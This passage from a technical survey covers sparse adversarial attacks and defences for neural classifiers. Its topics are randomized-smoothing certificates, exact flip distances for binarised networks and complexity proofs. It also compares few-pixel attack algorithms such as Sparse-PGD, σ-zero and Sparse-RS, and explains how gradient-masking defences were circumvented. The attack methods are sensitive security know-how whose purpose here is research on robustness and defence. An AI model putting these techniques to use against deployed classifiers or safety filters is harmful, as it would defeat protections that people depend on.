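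They solve this by using two probabilities, a small one for turning 0s into 1s and a large one for turning 1s into 0s. The certificate then has two radii, one for deleted 1s and one for added 1s. As in the table above, the calculation groups copies by how many of the changed bits they have flipped, which gives only r + 1 groups however large the input is. Lee and colleagues had grouped copies by their differences from both inputs over all n coordinates, which gives up to (n + 1)² groups. For ImageNet, the new grouping gives the same certificates and cuts the time to compute them from four days to 2.5 milliseconds, not counting the time for the votes.

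Bojchevski and colleagues used a graph neural network as the base classifier. They measured the largest certified radius for changes to the nodes' binary attributes and averaged it over all nodes.

| Noise | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every bit with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation, keeping 20% of the bits | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Add ones with probability 0.01, delete with 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
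| Add ones with probability 0.01, delete with 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Add none, delete with probability 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row is simple enough to check by hand. If the attacker deletes r ones, the original and attacked inputs can produce the same copy only when the noise deletes those r ones from the original too, which has probability 0.8^r. Working through the groups shows that the correct class needs a share of the vote above 1 − 0.8^r/2. For ten deletions this is about 95%, which a good classifier can reach. If the attacker adds r ones, the noise has to remove all of them for the attacked input to produce a copy that the original could also produce. That probability is also 0.8^r, but it has to exceed one half even when the vote is unanimous, so no node can be certified against more than three additions.

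The large deletion radius applies even when attackers mostly add things, as they do with malicious PDF files, because the defender computes the certificate on the input that arrives, after any attack. If the attacker has added ones, deleting them from the received input recovers the clean one. Bojchevski and colleagues make this argument for graphs, where adding links is often easier than removing them.

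Their results are weaker for links than for attributes. Most nodes have so few neighbours that a few new links can outweigh the real ones. They conclude that none of the graph networks they tested is really robust to such changes.

### Several acceptable answers, and text

Many systems return a short list instead of a single answer, and a list is easier to protect. In *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) certify that the correct class stays among the few classes with the most votes under ablation. To push it out of the top three, an attacker has to lift three rivals above it, splitting among them the votes of the copies that include a changed pixel. Suppose the correct class has 50% of the votes and its rivals have 20%, 15%, 10% and less. With the ImageNet setting of k = 1,000, the correct class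 is guaranteed to stay first if up to 8 pixels are changed, and to stay in the top three if up to 15 are changed.

The tests used 500 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image. When an attacker may change any five pixels, the certified accuracy on ImageNet is 60.8% for the top prediction and 69.2% for the top three. On CIFAR-10 it is 63.6% and 78.0%. A certificate designed for Euclidean distance guarantees much less when converted to a number of changed pixels, with a top-three accuracy of only 9.0% on ImageNet.

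Jia and colleagues also prove that the radius for first place is the largest possible if we know nothing about the base classifier except its votes. For longer lists, it is at most one pixel short of the largest. Any further improvement therefore has to come from a better base classifier, a kind of noise other than ablation, or some knowledge of how the base classifier works, rather than from a better proof.

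For text, the natural measure is edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced words or word fragments (tokens). It differs from Hamming distance because inserting one token shifts all the later ones. But replacing r tokens takes r edits, so an edit-distance certificate also covers replacements. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) test a smoothed language model that sorts news articles into four topics. Its accuracy is 91.0% on unaltered articles, and its certified accuracy is 84.7% for one edit, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five. This is a steep decline for an easy task, and an attacker can often change five tokens in a news article without changing its topic.

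### What a certificate costs

Smoothing reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the base classifier has to work from damaged copies. In Levine and Feizi's experiments the loss grows with the difficulty of the task:

| Data | Unprotected accuracy | Accuracy with ablation | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (k = 45) | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (k = 75) | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
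| ImageNet (k = 1,000) | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

On CIFAR-10, keeping 150 pixels instead of 75 brings the accuracy back up to 85.2% but lowers the median radius to 4.

The second drawback is the amount of computation. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 pixels out of 784, so nobody can count the full vote. Levine and Feizi estimate it from 10,000 random copies for each answer and use 11,000 for each certificate (1,000 to find the leading class and 10,000 to bound its share). Lee and colleagues used 100,000 copies, and Bojchevski and colleagues used a million for graphs. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, even a modest certificate takes about 2,000 calls to the model for each input, which is often too much computation for large models in daily use.

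Because the vote is a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, which was 95% for each image in Levine and Feizi's experiments and 99.9% in Lee and colleagues'. The defender therefore has to use a cautious lower estimate of the winning share. To certify eight pixels at k = 45, for example, the true share must be above 87.8%, so the sampled share must be about 88.4% with 10,000 copies. With more copies, the required sampled share gets closer to 87.8% but always stays above it.

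The certificate also applies to the full vote, but a working system returns the winner of a sample of votes. If the two leading classes are too close to separate, the system abstains. It abstains more often when the base classifier is worse, on 5.65% of MNIST images at k = 5 compared with 0.45% at k = 45.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose to reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They run the full certificate in advance on a few hundred sample inputs and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new input, the model classifies a single noisy copy, and the system approves the input if the model's confidence is above the threshold. Choosing the label still takes about 50 calls in their image experiments. The threshold ensures that, on average, an attacker can get a changed answer approved for at most 5% of inputs. This guarantee does not apply to any particular input,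 and the error rate may be higher for some classes. Certified accuracy on the news articles also falls, from 84.7% to 66.3% for one edit and from 14.5% to 4.5% for five, where the faster check covers only insertions. A company auditing a large dataset might accept the weaker guarantee, but a bank reading cheques probably wouldn't, because a forger could look for the inputs on which the check fails.

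### Attackers who ignore the certificate

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. One of their objections is that a certificate covers only the kind of change it was built for. Rotating an image by a few degrees alters far more than eight pixels, so an ablation certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate also doesn't cover a change to every pixel, even one too faint to see.

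Defenders can design certificates for other attackers, but each one takes new work. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, consider an attacker who can change only some pixels, each by a limited amount. They add noise to a random selection of pixels and mark those pixels for the base classifier. If the selection misses a changed pixel, the copy counts as touched, as in ablation. If it includes every changed pixel, the noise only has to mask a limited change, so the base classifier can still get some information from the noisy pixels.

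Separate certificates for two inputs also don't guarantee protection when both are changed. Delattre and colleagues study safety filters that judge a text and an image together, where each may be harmless alone but the combination harmful. A certificate for the text assumes that the image is unaltered, and vice versa, so an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the decision by altering both. The researchers derive a joint certificate that allows a number of changed tokens and a Euclidean change to the image together. They also tried the closest equivalent of ablation, which hides random parts of the text and the image, but it certified no examples in their test. When the harm lies in the combination, hiding most of the text and image tends to hide the harm too.

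Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already attacked the input. An adversarial input can have its own certified radius, within which the classifier keeps giving the wrong answer. Their extreme example is a classifier that always gives the same class 75% of the votes. Every input is certified, but the classifier is useless. Attackers who can see the certificates also learn how far they have to move an input.

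Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it already deals with the useless classifier, though that example is a fair warning against reporting radii alone. A certificate for an attacked input is also informative, because Hamming distance is the same in both directions. If the received image has a certified radius of eight and the attacker changed at most eight pixels, then the original image lies within that radius and gets the same answer, so the attack didn't cause any error in it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for attackers who stay within the bound. The defender therefore needs an independent reason to expect the attacker to stay within the bound, such as a spammer's need to keep the message readable. There is no such reason when the attacker can repaint a whole image.

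## Does the few-inputs argument survive when each input is only 0 or 1?

In the few-inputs argument of Shamir and colleagues, the attacker can keep adjusting the same m + 1 coordinates, by any amount, until the network's scores match those of the target. A binary input can only be flipped between 0 and 1, so the proof doesn't apply, but about m + 1 flips might still be enough in practice. Simple examples and exact measurements on small networks can test this.

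### What eleven bits can reach

For a ten-class digit network, m + 1 is 11. If the attacker may change 11 given pixels and each must be black or white, they can make only 2^11 = 2,048 images, which produce at most 2,048 combinations of the ten scores. The target's exact combination will almost never be among them.

If we can choose which pixels to flip, about 1.6 × 10^24 images lie within 11 flips of a given one. In the real-valued experiment on MNIST, all ten scores matched the target's to two decimal places. If each score ranges over 20 points, it can take about 2,000 values at that precision, which gives 2,000^10, or about 10^33, combinations. That is over 600 million times the number of images, so matching all ten scores this closely is still very unlikely, even with a free choice of pixels.

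However, the attacker only needs to get the label they want, and many combinations of scores give the same label. Unlike an unbounded real number, a bit has a limited range and no intermediate values. The lack of intermediate values is enough to rule out matching the scores exactly. The limited range can also protect the label, and grey pixels have a limited range too. Shamir and colleagues leave open how many more coordinates an attacker would need to change to keep every pixel within its range.

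### One pixel or fourteen

Daniely and Schacham's linear example answers that question for one simple classifier, where an attacker has to flip at least 14 of 784 bits. Every weight has size 1/28, and the attacker has to bring the score down from 1 to 0. An attacker who changes a single coordinate has to move it by 28, for example from 1 to −27. If the attacker changes r coordinates by equal amounts, each has to move by 28/r. A coordinate that must stay between −1 and +1 can move by at most 2, so the minimum is still 14 when intermediate values are allowed.

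When each input is 0 or 1, this classifier is a majority vote in which each pixel counts for or against the current answer. At a score of 1, 406 pixels count for it and 378 against. Flipping a pixel moves it to the other side, so flipping 14 of the 406 produces a tie. A score of this size is typical, because the scores of random strings have a standard deviation of 1.

The classifier has one score, so by the few-inputs argument, two changes should be enough. This holds for unbounded inputs, where one change is enough, but not for bits. The gap between the predicted and required number of changes grows with the size of the input. With a million bits and weights scaled in the same way, the attacker needs at least 500 flips, while the prediction is still two.

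A classifier can also be far more fragile than the majority vote. The earlier example that copies a single bit has the same number of inputs, scores and classes, but flipping that bit always changes its output.

The same range is possible with ten classes. Suppose each digit has its own four-bit pattern. If a network reads the pattern from four pixels, an attacker can reach any class with at most four flips. If it instead divides the image into four blocks of 196 pixels and takes a majority vote in each, an attacker who starts from four unanimous blocks needs at least 98 flips to change one bit of the pattern. So with binary inputs, the number of classes doesn't determine the distance, and we have to measure it on trained networks.

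### Exact distances for two small networks

Shi and colleagues found exact distances for two small networks that classify black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels as the digit 1 or 2. Each network applies a 3-by-3 filter, then a 2-by-2 filter, and feeds the results into a single output unit. The units are step units, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

With binary inputs, each step unit computes a true-or-false function of true-or-false values. Shi and colleagues convert each unit into a decision diagram, a flow chart that checks one bit at a time and ends in a 0 or a 1. They then connect the diagrams the way the units are connected and compile the result into a single logical circuit. Compiling can be very slow, but afterwards some normally intractable questions can be answered in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

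If the network is available as a decision diagram, a short recursion gives the distance from any input. At each bit, the attacker can keep the present value for free or flip it at a cost of one:

$$d = \min(d_{\text{keep}},\ 1 + d_{\text{flip}})$$

The number of further changes needed is zero if a path ends in the other answer and infinite if it ends in the original answer. For example, the one-unit classifier from the first section answers 1 if 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. With A and B on and C off at the start, the distance is two. If C stays off, the answer is 1 as long as A or B is on, so the attacker has to switch both off. If the attacker switches C on, the answer is 1 only if A and B are both on, so switching off either one is then enough. The recursion visits each node of the diagram once, so it doesn't have to go through every possible input.

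To find the average distance over all inputs, Shi and colleagues start with the set of inputs that get the answer 1 and remove every input that leaves the set when one bit is flipped. The removed inputs are at distance one. Repeating the step on the remaining set gives the inputs at distance two, and so on until the set is empty. The circuit lets them count each set without listing its members. The same procedure works for inputs that get the answer 0.

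| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the circuit | 1,298 | 203 |
| Mean distance over all 2^256 inputs | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest distance of any input | 27 | 13 |
| Mean distance over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting weights, yet one mean distance is more than three times the other.

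The few-inputs argument predicts two changes for these networks if m is the number of scores, or three if it is the number of classes. Network 1 needs an average of 4.47 flips per test image, so some real digits need five or more. These distances are exact, so no attack could succeed with fewer flips.

But the mean of 11.77 makes Network 1 look more robust than it is. Both filters move two pixels or units at a time and stop short of the right and bottom edges, so the output depends on at most 13 × 13 = 169 of the 256 pixels. By Harper's inequality, a network that splits the strings of 169 bits evenly between two answers can't have a mean distance above about 6. Network 1 can reach 11.77 only if it gives one of its answers to about 5% of strings or fewer. Most random strings are then far from the boundary because the other class is so small.

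Test images are closer to the boundary than random strings are in both networks. De Palma and colleagues found the opposite when they trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, so the average distance for random strings is a poor guide to the distance for images.

Shi and colleagues also trained a network to tell 0s from 1s, with 98.74% accuracy, and found three pixels that, when all white, make it answer 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer from 1 to 0 on any image by making those three pixels white, which takes at most three flips. These pixels are the kind of small fixed set that the few-inputs argument describes, even though three bits have only eight settings. Changing a 0 to a 1 looks harder. For the image of a 1 that they examined, the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the answer 1 consists of three patches of black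 pixels and two white pixels.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

For a single unit, the attacker can find the distance by ranking the bits by how much flipping each one moves the sum towards the threshold, then flipping them in that order until the sum crosses it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the problem takes polynomial time for single units and for a broad class of decision diagrams, but is NP-complete for networks with several layers.

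To prove that checking robustness to a given number of flips is coNP-complete, Shi and colleagues start from a problem already known to be coNP-complete, deciding whether a logical formula written as an OR of ANDs is true for every setting of its n variables. They add one new variable and define a classifier that answers 1 if the formula or the new variable is true. From any input where the new variable is true, an attacker can change the answer to 0 only by making that variable false and finding a setting of the others that makes the formula false. If the formula is always true, no such setting exists, so no number of flips is enough. A fast way to decide whether the input withstands up to n + 1 flips would therefore also decide whether the formula is always true.

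The average distance seems even harder to compute. Suppose the classifier answers 1 exactly when the formula and the new variable are both true. Each input classified as 1 is then one flip from the boundary, because switching off the new variable changes the answer. The sum of these inputs' distances therefore equals the number of settings that make the formula true, and counting them is generally thought to be harder than finding one.

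The problem stays hard when the weights are simpler. In a binarised neural network, every hidden unit outputs −1 or +1, and usually every weight is −1 or +1 too. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, show how to build a logical formula from these units. For example, a unit that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2 gives −1 only when all three inputs are −1, so it computes OR. Another unit can check that every clause of the formula is true. Deciding whether any input makes a binarised network give a particular answer is therefore NP-complete.

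They also consider an attacker who covers a rectangle of the image. If the attacker can choose each covered pixel separately, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from combining these separate choices. If the whole rectangle must have one shade, the question can be decided in polynomial time. As the shade varies, each first-layer unit switches at most once, so N such units give at most N + 1 cases to check for each position of the rectangle.

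### Networks with ten classes

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) computed exact distances for binarised networks that classify all ten MNIST digits. Because the weights are −1 or +1, each unit just checks whether at least k of its n inputs have the value that raises its sum, and a decision diagram of roughly k(n − k) nodes can represent that check. Combining the units is the slow part. Encoding a network's outputs for all possible inputs took about three hours with 36 input bits and didn't finish within eight hours with 64. Zhang and colleagues therefore encoded only the inputs within a few flips of a given image, which worked even for some networks with 784 input bits.

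They measured the largest number of flips that could never cause an error, using ten test images, one of each digit. The next table leaves out the images that a network misclassified before any flips.

| Input bits | Units in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | Flips that each correctly classified image withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75.2% | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 71.1% | 0, 0, 2, 3 |
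| 100 | 100, 50 | 77.4% | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.2% | 0, then 6 for each of eight images |

In the three smaller networks, an image that withstands at most four flips can be misclassified after five, so every correctly classified image is at most five flips from an error. This is well below m + 1 = 11. The network with 784 input bits is more robust on most images, although one flip is enough to make it misclassify the 1. The eight values of 6 look like a limit of the search, especially since they stay at 6 when Zhang and colleagues allow up to 3% of the nearby inputs to be misclassified, so it seems safest to read them as "at least six". Even so, each value rules out errors on about 3 × 10^14 nearby images.

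None of these results disproves the prediction of 11 flips for ten-class networks, because no image is known to withstand that many. They also concern untargeted attacks, while the few-inputs argument is about targeted ones, which can need more changes. For example, within two flips of the image of a 1, the 784-bit network's only wrong output is 2, so an attacker who wants one of the other eight digits needs at least three flips.

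### The same network with unbounded pixels

We can estimate how much the 784-bit network gains from having binary inputs. Its first layer has only 30 units, and its answer depends only on which of them output +1. If an attacker can put those units in the same state as an image of another class does, the network will answer with that class. Each unit switches at a hyperplane, so if the pixels were real numbers, the hyperplane theorem of Shamir and colleagues would apply to the first layer.

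Suppose the attacker changes five pixels by the same very large amount, each either up or down. Every weight is −1 or +1, so each change pushes a given unit up or down with equal force, and the unit follows the majority of the five. There are about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose the pixels and 32 ways to choose the directions, which gives about 8 × 10^13 combinations. The 30 units have only 2^30 possible states, about a billion. If the weights behave like random signs, five unbounded pixels should be enough to produce almost any state, and therefore any class the network can output. But when every pixel has to stay black or white, flipping up to six pixels never changes the answer on eight of the ten test images.

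This estimate depends on the assumption about the weights, which nobody has checked for this network. If the assumption holds, the network is vulnerable to a few unbounded changes but resists a slightly larger number of flips.

### More accurate networks

An accuracy of 88.2% is low for MNIST, and exact methods have trouble with better networks. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) describes two other exact approaches. One turns the problem into a logical formula, and the other turns it into linear inequalities with whole-number variables. Both are sound and complete, so they never certify a vulnerable input as robust and, given enough time, always reach an answer. But much of the work with logical formulas limits how much each pixel can change instead of how many pixels can change. Such a limit is useless for bits, because any limit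 below 1 forbids every flip and a limit of 1 allows all of them.

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) uses linear inequalities and limits the L1 distance, the total size of the changes to all pixels. Its nine MNIST networks take grey images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and have error rates between 2.3% and 7.5%. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so if an image is safe up to an L1 distance of 7, no change to seven pixels can alter its predicted class, whether the new values are black, white or grey.

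The solver searches for the largest lead any wrong class can gain over the correct one within the permitted distance. If an upper bound on that lead is zero or less, the image is safe. Kim and Luedtke speed up the search by working through the network one layer at a time. They first look for units that can't switch within the permitted distance, then for combinations of values that two units can't have together. On 445 test problems, these steps cut the typical number of cases the solver had to explore from about 9,200 to 7.

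For each network, they looked for the largest L1 distance they could prove safe on ten images, allowing an hour per attempt. The averages from their best method range from 3.88 to 7.35. On the smallest network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, all five methods gave an average of 7.23. The solver usually finished in time on that network, so 7.23 is probably close to the true L1 distance, apart from the coarse steps of the search. The number of pixels an attacker must change may be larger, because an L1 attacker can also spread small changes over many pixels.

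On the largest and most accurate network, the best method proved an average of only 3.88. This doesn't show that the network is more fragile, because the result depends heavily on how much the solver can do in an hour. An older formulation proved only 0.64 on the same network and images. As networks get larger, it becomes harder to tell whether a low result reflects real fragility or an unfinished calculation.

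Heuristic solvers can handle large problems too, but they don't prove that the set of flips they find is the smallest. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, express the search for the fewest flips in a form suited to simulated annealing and similar methods. Their largest example is a network with 784 input pixels, only seven hidden units and 66% accuracy. The solver was allowed up to 128 flips and found a set that changed the network's answer. This proves that the image is vulnerable within that limit, but a smaller set might exist.

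All these networks also use step or sign units, whose output stays constant until their input crosses a threshold. The path-following argument is about ReLU networks, where small changes to the input usually change the scores. The exact results show that a trained network on bits can need more than m + 1 flips, but they don't establish how often ordinary ReLU networks do.

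## How many changes do attacks need on trained and hardened classifiers?

Exact methods can't yet handle the large ReLU networks that classify photographs, so researchers attack these networks and count the changes, which gives upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial input. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines three strong attacks on an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels and belong to ten classes. The network still classified 5.7% of the test images correctly when the attacks could change five pixels, and 0.1% when they could change ten. A network trained to resist sparse attacks still classified 61.3% correctly when the attacks could change 20 pixels. Some of those images are robust to such changes, but for others the attacks missed adversarial inputs that exist.

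### How an attack chooses its pixels

An attacker can choose 20 pixels out of 1,024 in about 5 × 10^41 ways, and also has to pick a colour for each. Attacks differ mainly in how they narrow this choice.

A greedy attack ranks the pixels and changes them one at a time. The search on black-and-white digits described earlier tried every pixel again after each flip. GreedyPixel, an attack for colour images, ranks the pixels only once, by the gradient at the unaltered image. This ranking can become outdated after only a few pixels change.

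Another attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on the whole image, then projects the result back into the budget by keeping the r most important changes and undoing the others. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, note that this attack easily gets stuck, and separate the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. Their attack gives every pixel a score, selects the r highest-scoring pixels, and uses the gradient to adjust both the scores and the colours. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the attack still hasn't succeeded, it draws new scores at random.

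A slight change to a pixel's score usually doesn't change whether the attack selects that pixel, which makes the scores hard to optimise with gradients. Zhong and Liu therefore apply the selection when they run the network but leave it out when they calculate the gradient for the scores. One version of their attack updates the colours of the selected pixels only, while the other updates the colour of every pixel, so that a pixel already has a useful colour when the attack selects it.

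Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth function. If δᵢ is the change to value i, their stand-in for the Hamming distance is

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

with σ = 0.001. A change of 1 adds 0.999 to the sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The sum is therefore close to a count, but it has a gradient that an attacker can follow. It also leaves many tiny changes that are not quite zero, so the attack deletes every change below a threshold. The threshold rises while the altered image fools the network and falls while it doesn't. Without the deletion step, the attack altered nearly all 3,072 colour values of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A later attack, in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), uses a smoothed count for single values, whole pixels or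 groups of pixels. Under mild conditions, it provably settles at a point where small adjustments no longer help, though that point needn't be the smallest attack.

Other attacks search at random and need no gradient. The one-pixel attack of 2017 used an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidate changes and produces new ones from them. Sparse-RS, a later random search, starts by changing r random pixels and then repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It sets the red, green and blue values of each new pixel to the lowest or highest possible, and keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. It swaps most of the pixels at first and only one or two near the end.

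### When the gradient misleads

The gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but a sparse attack makes large ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the error. Let the margin be the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, so that the attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. If changing pixel i by v changes the margin by Δ, and g is the gradient at that pixel, then

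$$|\Delta - g \cdot v| \leq \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. If λ is large, the prediction can be wrong even about whether a change helps.

The predictions are poor. On nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, the correlation was negative, so the pixels that were predicted to be best tended to be worse than average. Sparse-PGD accepts every step whether or not it helps, so it does badly on these networks.

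An attack can succeed in far fewer steps if it checks whether each change helps. In a simple model, 50 of the 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack on 20 pixels succeeds once it includes ten of the useful ones. An attack that tries a new random set of 20 pixels each time succeeds about once in 70 million attempts. If it instead swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help, it needs about 300 steps on average.

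The new attack in the 2026 paper, gradient-guided random search, combines the two ideas. It uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try swapping and their new colours, but keeps a swap only if it actually reduces the margin. When the attack kept every swap instead, it failed on between 11.5 and 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images.

The next table compares the attacks on the ordinary network and on the most robust one, which Zhong and Liu trained against their own attack. It gives the share of images each network still classifies correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

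| Attack | Ordinary network, 5 pixels | Sparse-trained network, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 83.3% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD (better of two versions) | 8.7% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 61.4% |
| Gradient-guided random search | 6.0% | 58.0% |
| The last three attacks combined | 5.0% | 56.3% |

When tested only with attacks that rely on the gradient, the second network appears to withstand 20 changed pixels on at least 80% of images. Random search lowers that figure to 61%. The gradient-guided search lowers it a little further, although no measurement of single swaps on this network suggests that its gradient is useful. The paper does not explain why.

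### How few changes are enough

σ-zero looks for the smallest successful change instead of working within a fixed budget, so it gives a distance for each image. Cinà and colleagues count the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, which makes a fully recoloured pixel worth three changes. They count an image as zero if the network already misclassifies it.

| Networks | Input values | Median number of values changed |
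|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3,072 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, seven hardened against faint or Euclidean changes | 3,072 | 10 to 15 |
| CIFAR-10, two hardened against L1 changes | 3,072 | 20 and 32 |
| MNIST, two hardened | 784 | 9 and 16 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 150,528 | 5 |

The few-inputs argument predicts that m + 1 changes are enough for a targeted attack, which is 11 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 1,001 for ImageNet. The median for an ordinary network is five changes on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, about half the prediction for CIFAR-10 and about 200 times below the one for ImageNet. Three hardened ImageNet networks have medians of 3, 13 and 23. These attacks are untargeted, so they should need fewer changes than targeted ones, but the number of classes is evidently a poor predictor of how many changes an attacker needs.

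Every network with a median above 11 is hardened. These medians don't contradict the prediction, because σ-zero may miss smaller changes and keeps every value within its normal range. But hardening a CIFAR-10 network at least doubles the number of changes the same attack needs, even when the developers hardened it against a different kind of change. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also finds, with two other attacks, that adversarial training generally forces an attacker to change more values.

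Little of this protection remains when an attack can change 20 whole pixels. With that budget, Zhong and Liu's combined attacks made an ordinary network misclassify every test image. Networks trained against faint changes to every pixel still classified between 5.3% and 6.7% of the images correctly, and networks trained against Euclidean changes between 4.9% and 14.1%. Networks trained against L1 changes did best, at about 17%, probably because L1 attacks also tend to change fairly few pixels.

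The two tables seem to conflict on σ-zero. Cinà and colleagues found that it beat Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons, but it comes well behind both on the ordinary network in the first table. Cinà and colleagues counted changed colour values and allowed 1,000 steps (2,000 for Sparse-RS), while the 2026 comparison counted changed pixels and allowed 10,000 steps. An attack that minimises the number of changed colour values isn't designed to group them in the same few pixels, and random search improves a lot with extra steps. On ImageNet with a budget of 50 pixels, σ-zero did about as well as the new attack on two of the five networks.

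### Defences that hide the way to the boundary

Several defences without randomness or voting made networks look robust because they disabled the attacks of the time. Defensive distillation is the best-known example. The developer trains one network, then trains a second on the class probabilities the first produces, softened so that the less likely classes still get a noticeable share. This was meant to make the second network respond more smoothly to small changes. In use, however, its scores were so far apart that its probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1, and their gradient was too close to zero for existing attacks to follow. Carlini and Wagner, whose few-pixel attack was described earlier, got round this by working directly with the difference between two scores, as σ-zero also does. Distillation had made the boundary harder to find but had not moved it far away. The malware detectors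 whose flat scores stopped early attacks had the same weakness.

Discretised input encodings replace each pixel's brightness with a row of bits, for example one bit for each of ten thresholds, switched on if the pixel is brighter than that threshold. A faint change usually crosses no threshold and disappears. The encoding's gradient is also zero almost everywhere, which stops a simple gradient attack. But an attacker can run the real encoding forwards and use a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, much as Zhong and Liu do with their selection step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method in 2018 to break one such encoding, called thermometer encoding.

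An encoding offers little protection against a sparse attacker, even in principle. Sparse-RS and the gradient-guided search set colour values to their extremes, which crosses every threshold in between. Sparse-RS also doesn't use the gradient.

Image filters look more promising because a median filter limits the influence of single pixels, but an attacker who knows about the filter can put the changes next to each other. If the attacker turns a 3-by-3 patch white, a median filter with a 3-by-3 window leaves at least five of the nine pixels white, at the centre and the middle of each side, because the patch fills more than half of the window there. Ordinary networks are very vulnerable to such patches. When Zhong and Liu attacked one with two 3-by-3 patches, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.9% to 1.7%. That network had no filter, so the result doesn't measure how much a filter would help,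 but it suggests that blocking scattered pixels isn't enough.

A defender can also try to detect attacked inputs and reject them. *USAD* (2026) tests statistical detectors on images in which Sparse-PGD had changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. The best two nearly always detected the attacks, while keeping false alarms at the intended rate. But Sparse-PGD is designed only to raise the classifier's error, not to evade detectors, so these results don't show whether the detectors would catch an attack that was. Shamir and colleagues recall that attackers quickly broke several detectors that appeared around 2017.

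### Training on sparse attacks

Adversarial training does change the boundary, but its success depends on the attack used in training. Zhong and Liu tested two networks trained against PGD₀, a weak search method. The better one still classified 61.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when they attacked it with PGD₀ at 20 pixels, but only 4.5% under the combined attacks.

Zhong and Liu therefore trained networks on images attacked with Sparse-PGD. For each batch of images, they ran 20 steps of the attack, then updated the network on the results. They allowed 120 changed pixels during training, six times as many as in the test, and chose at random between the two versions of the attack. They trained one network on attacked images only and another with TRADES, a method that trains the network to classify the original correctly and to give a similar answer for the attacked copy.

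At 20 pixels, the plain version had a robust accuracy of 36.2% and the TRADES version 61.7%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network. Both are much higher than the earlier training methods achieved against the same attacks. The TRADES version also classified 89.8% of unaltered images correctly, only about four points below the ordinary network.

### Why one attack step isn't enough

Running twenty attack steps on every batch makes adversarial training slow, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step. Robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to zero with plain adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES.

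One of the plain networks had overfitted to the one-step attack. It classified 77.5% of unaltered test images correctly and 90.4% of images after the one-step attack, perhaps because the changes the attack made had become a clue to the right answer. The combined attacks still fooled this network on every image.

When an attack makes faint changes to every pixel, this kind of failure usually happens because the single step is the wrong size, and existing remedies adjust the size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether size was the problem here by scaling the one-step changes down, but at a fifth of full strength the network still classified 69.1% of the images correctly. The stronger attacks chose almost entirely different pixels, so the one-step attack had changed the wrong ones and adjusting their colours could not fix it.

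A larger budget during training makes the one-step attack more likely to cover some of the right pixels, but it also makes training unstable. With a budget of 120 pixels, the plain one-step network classified only 32.5% of unaltered images correctly and still had no robustness.

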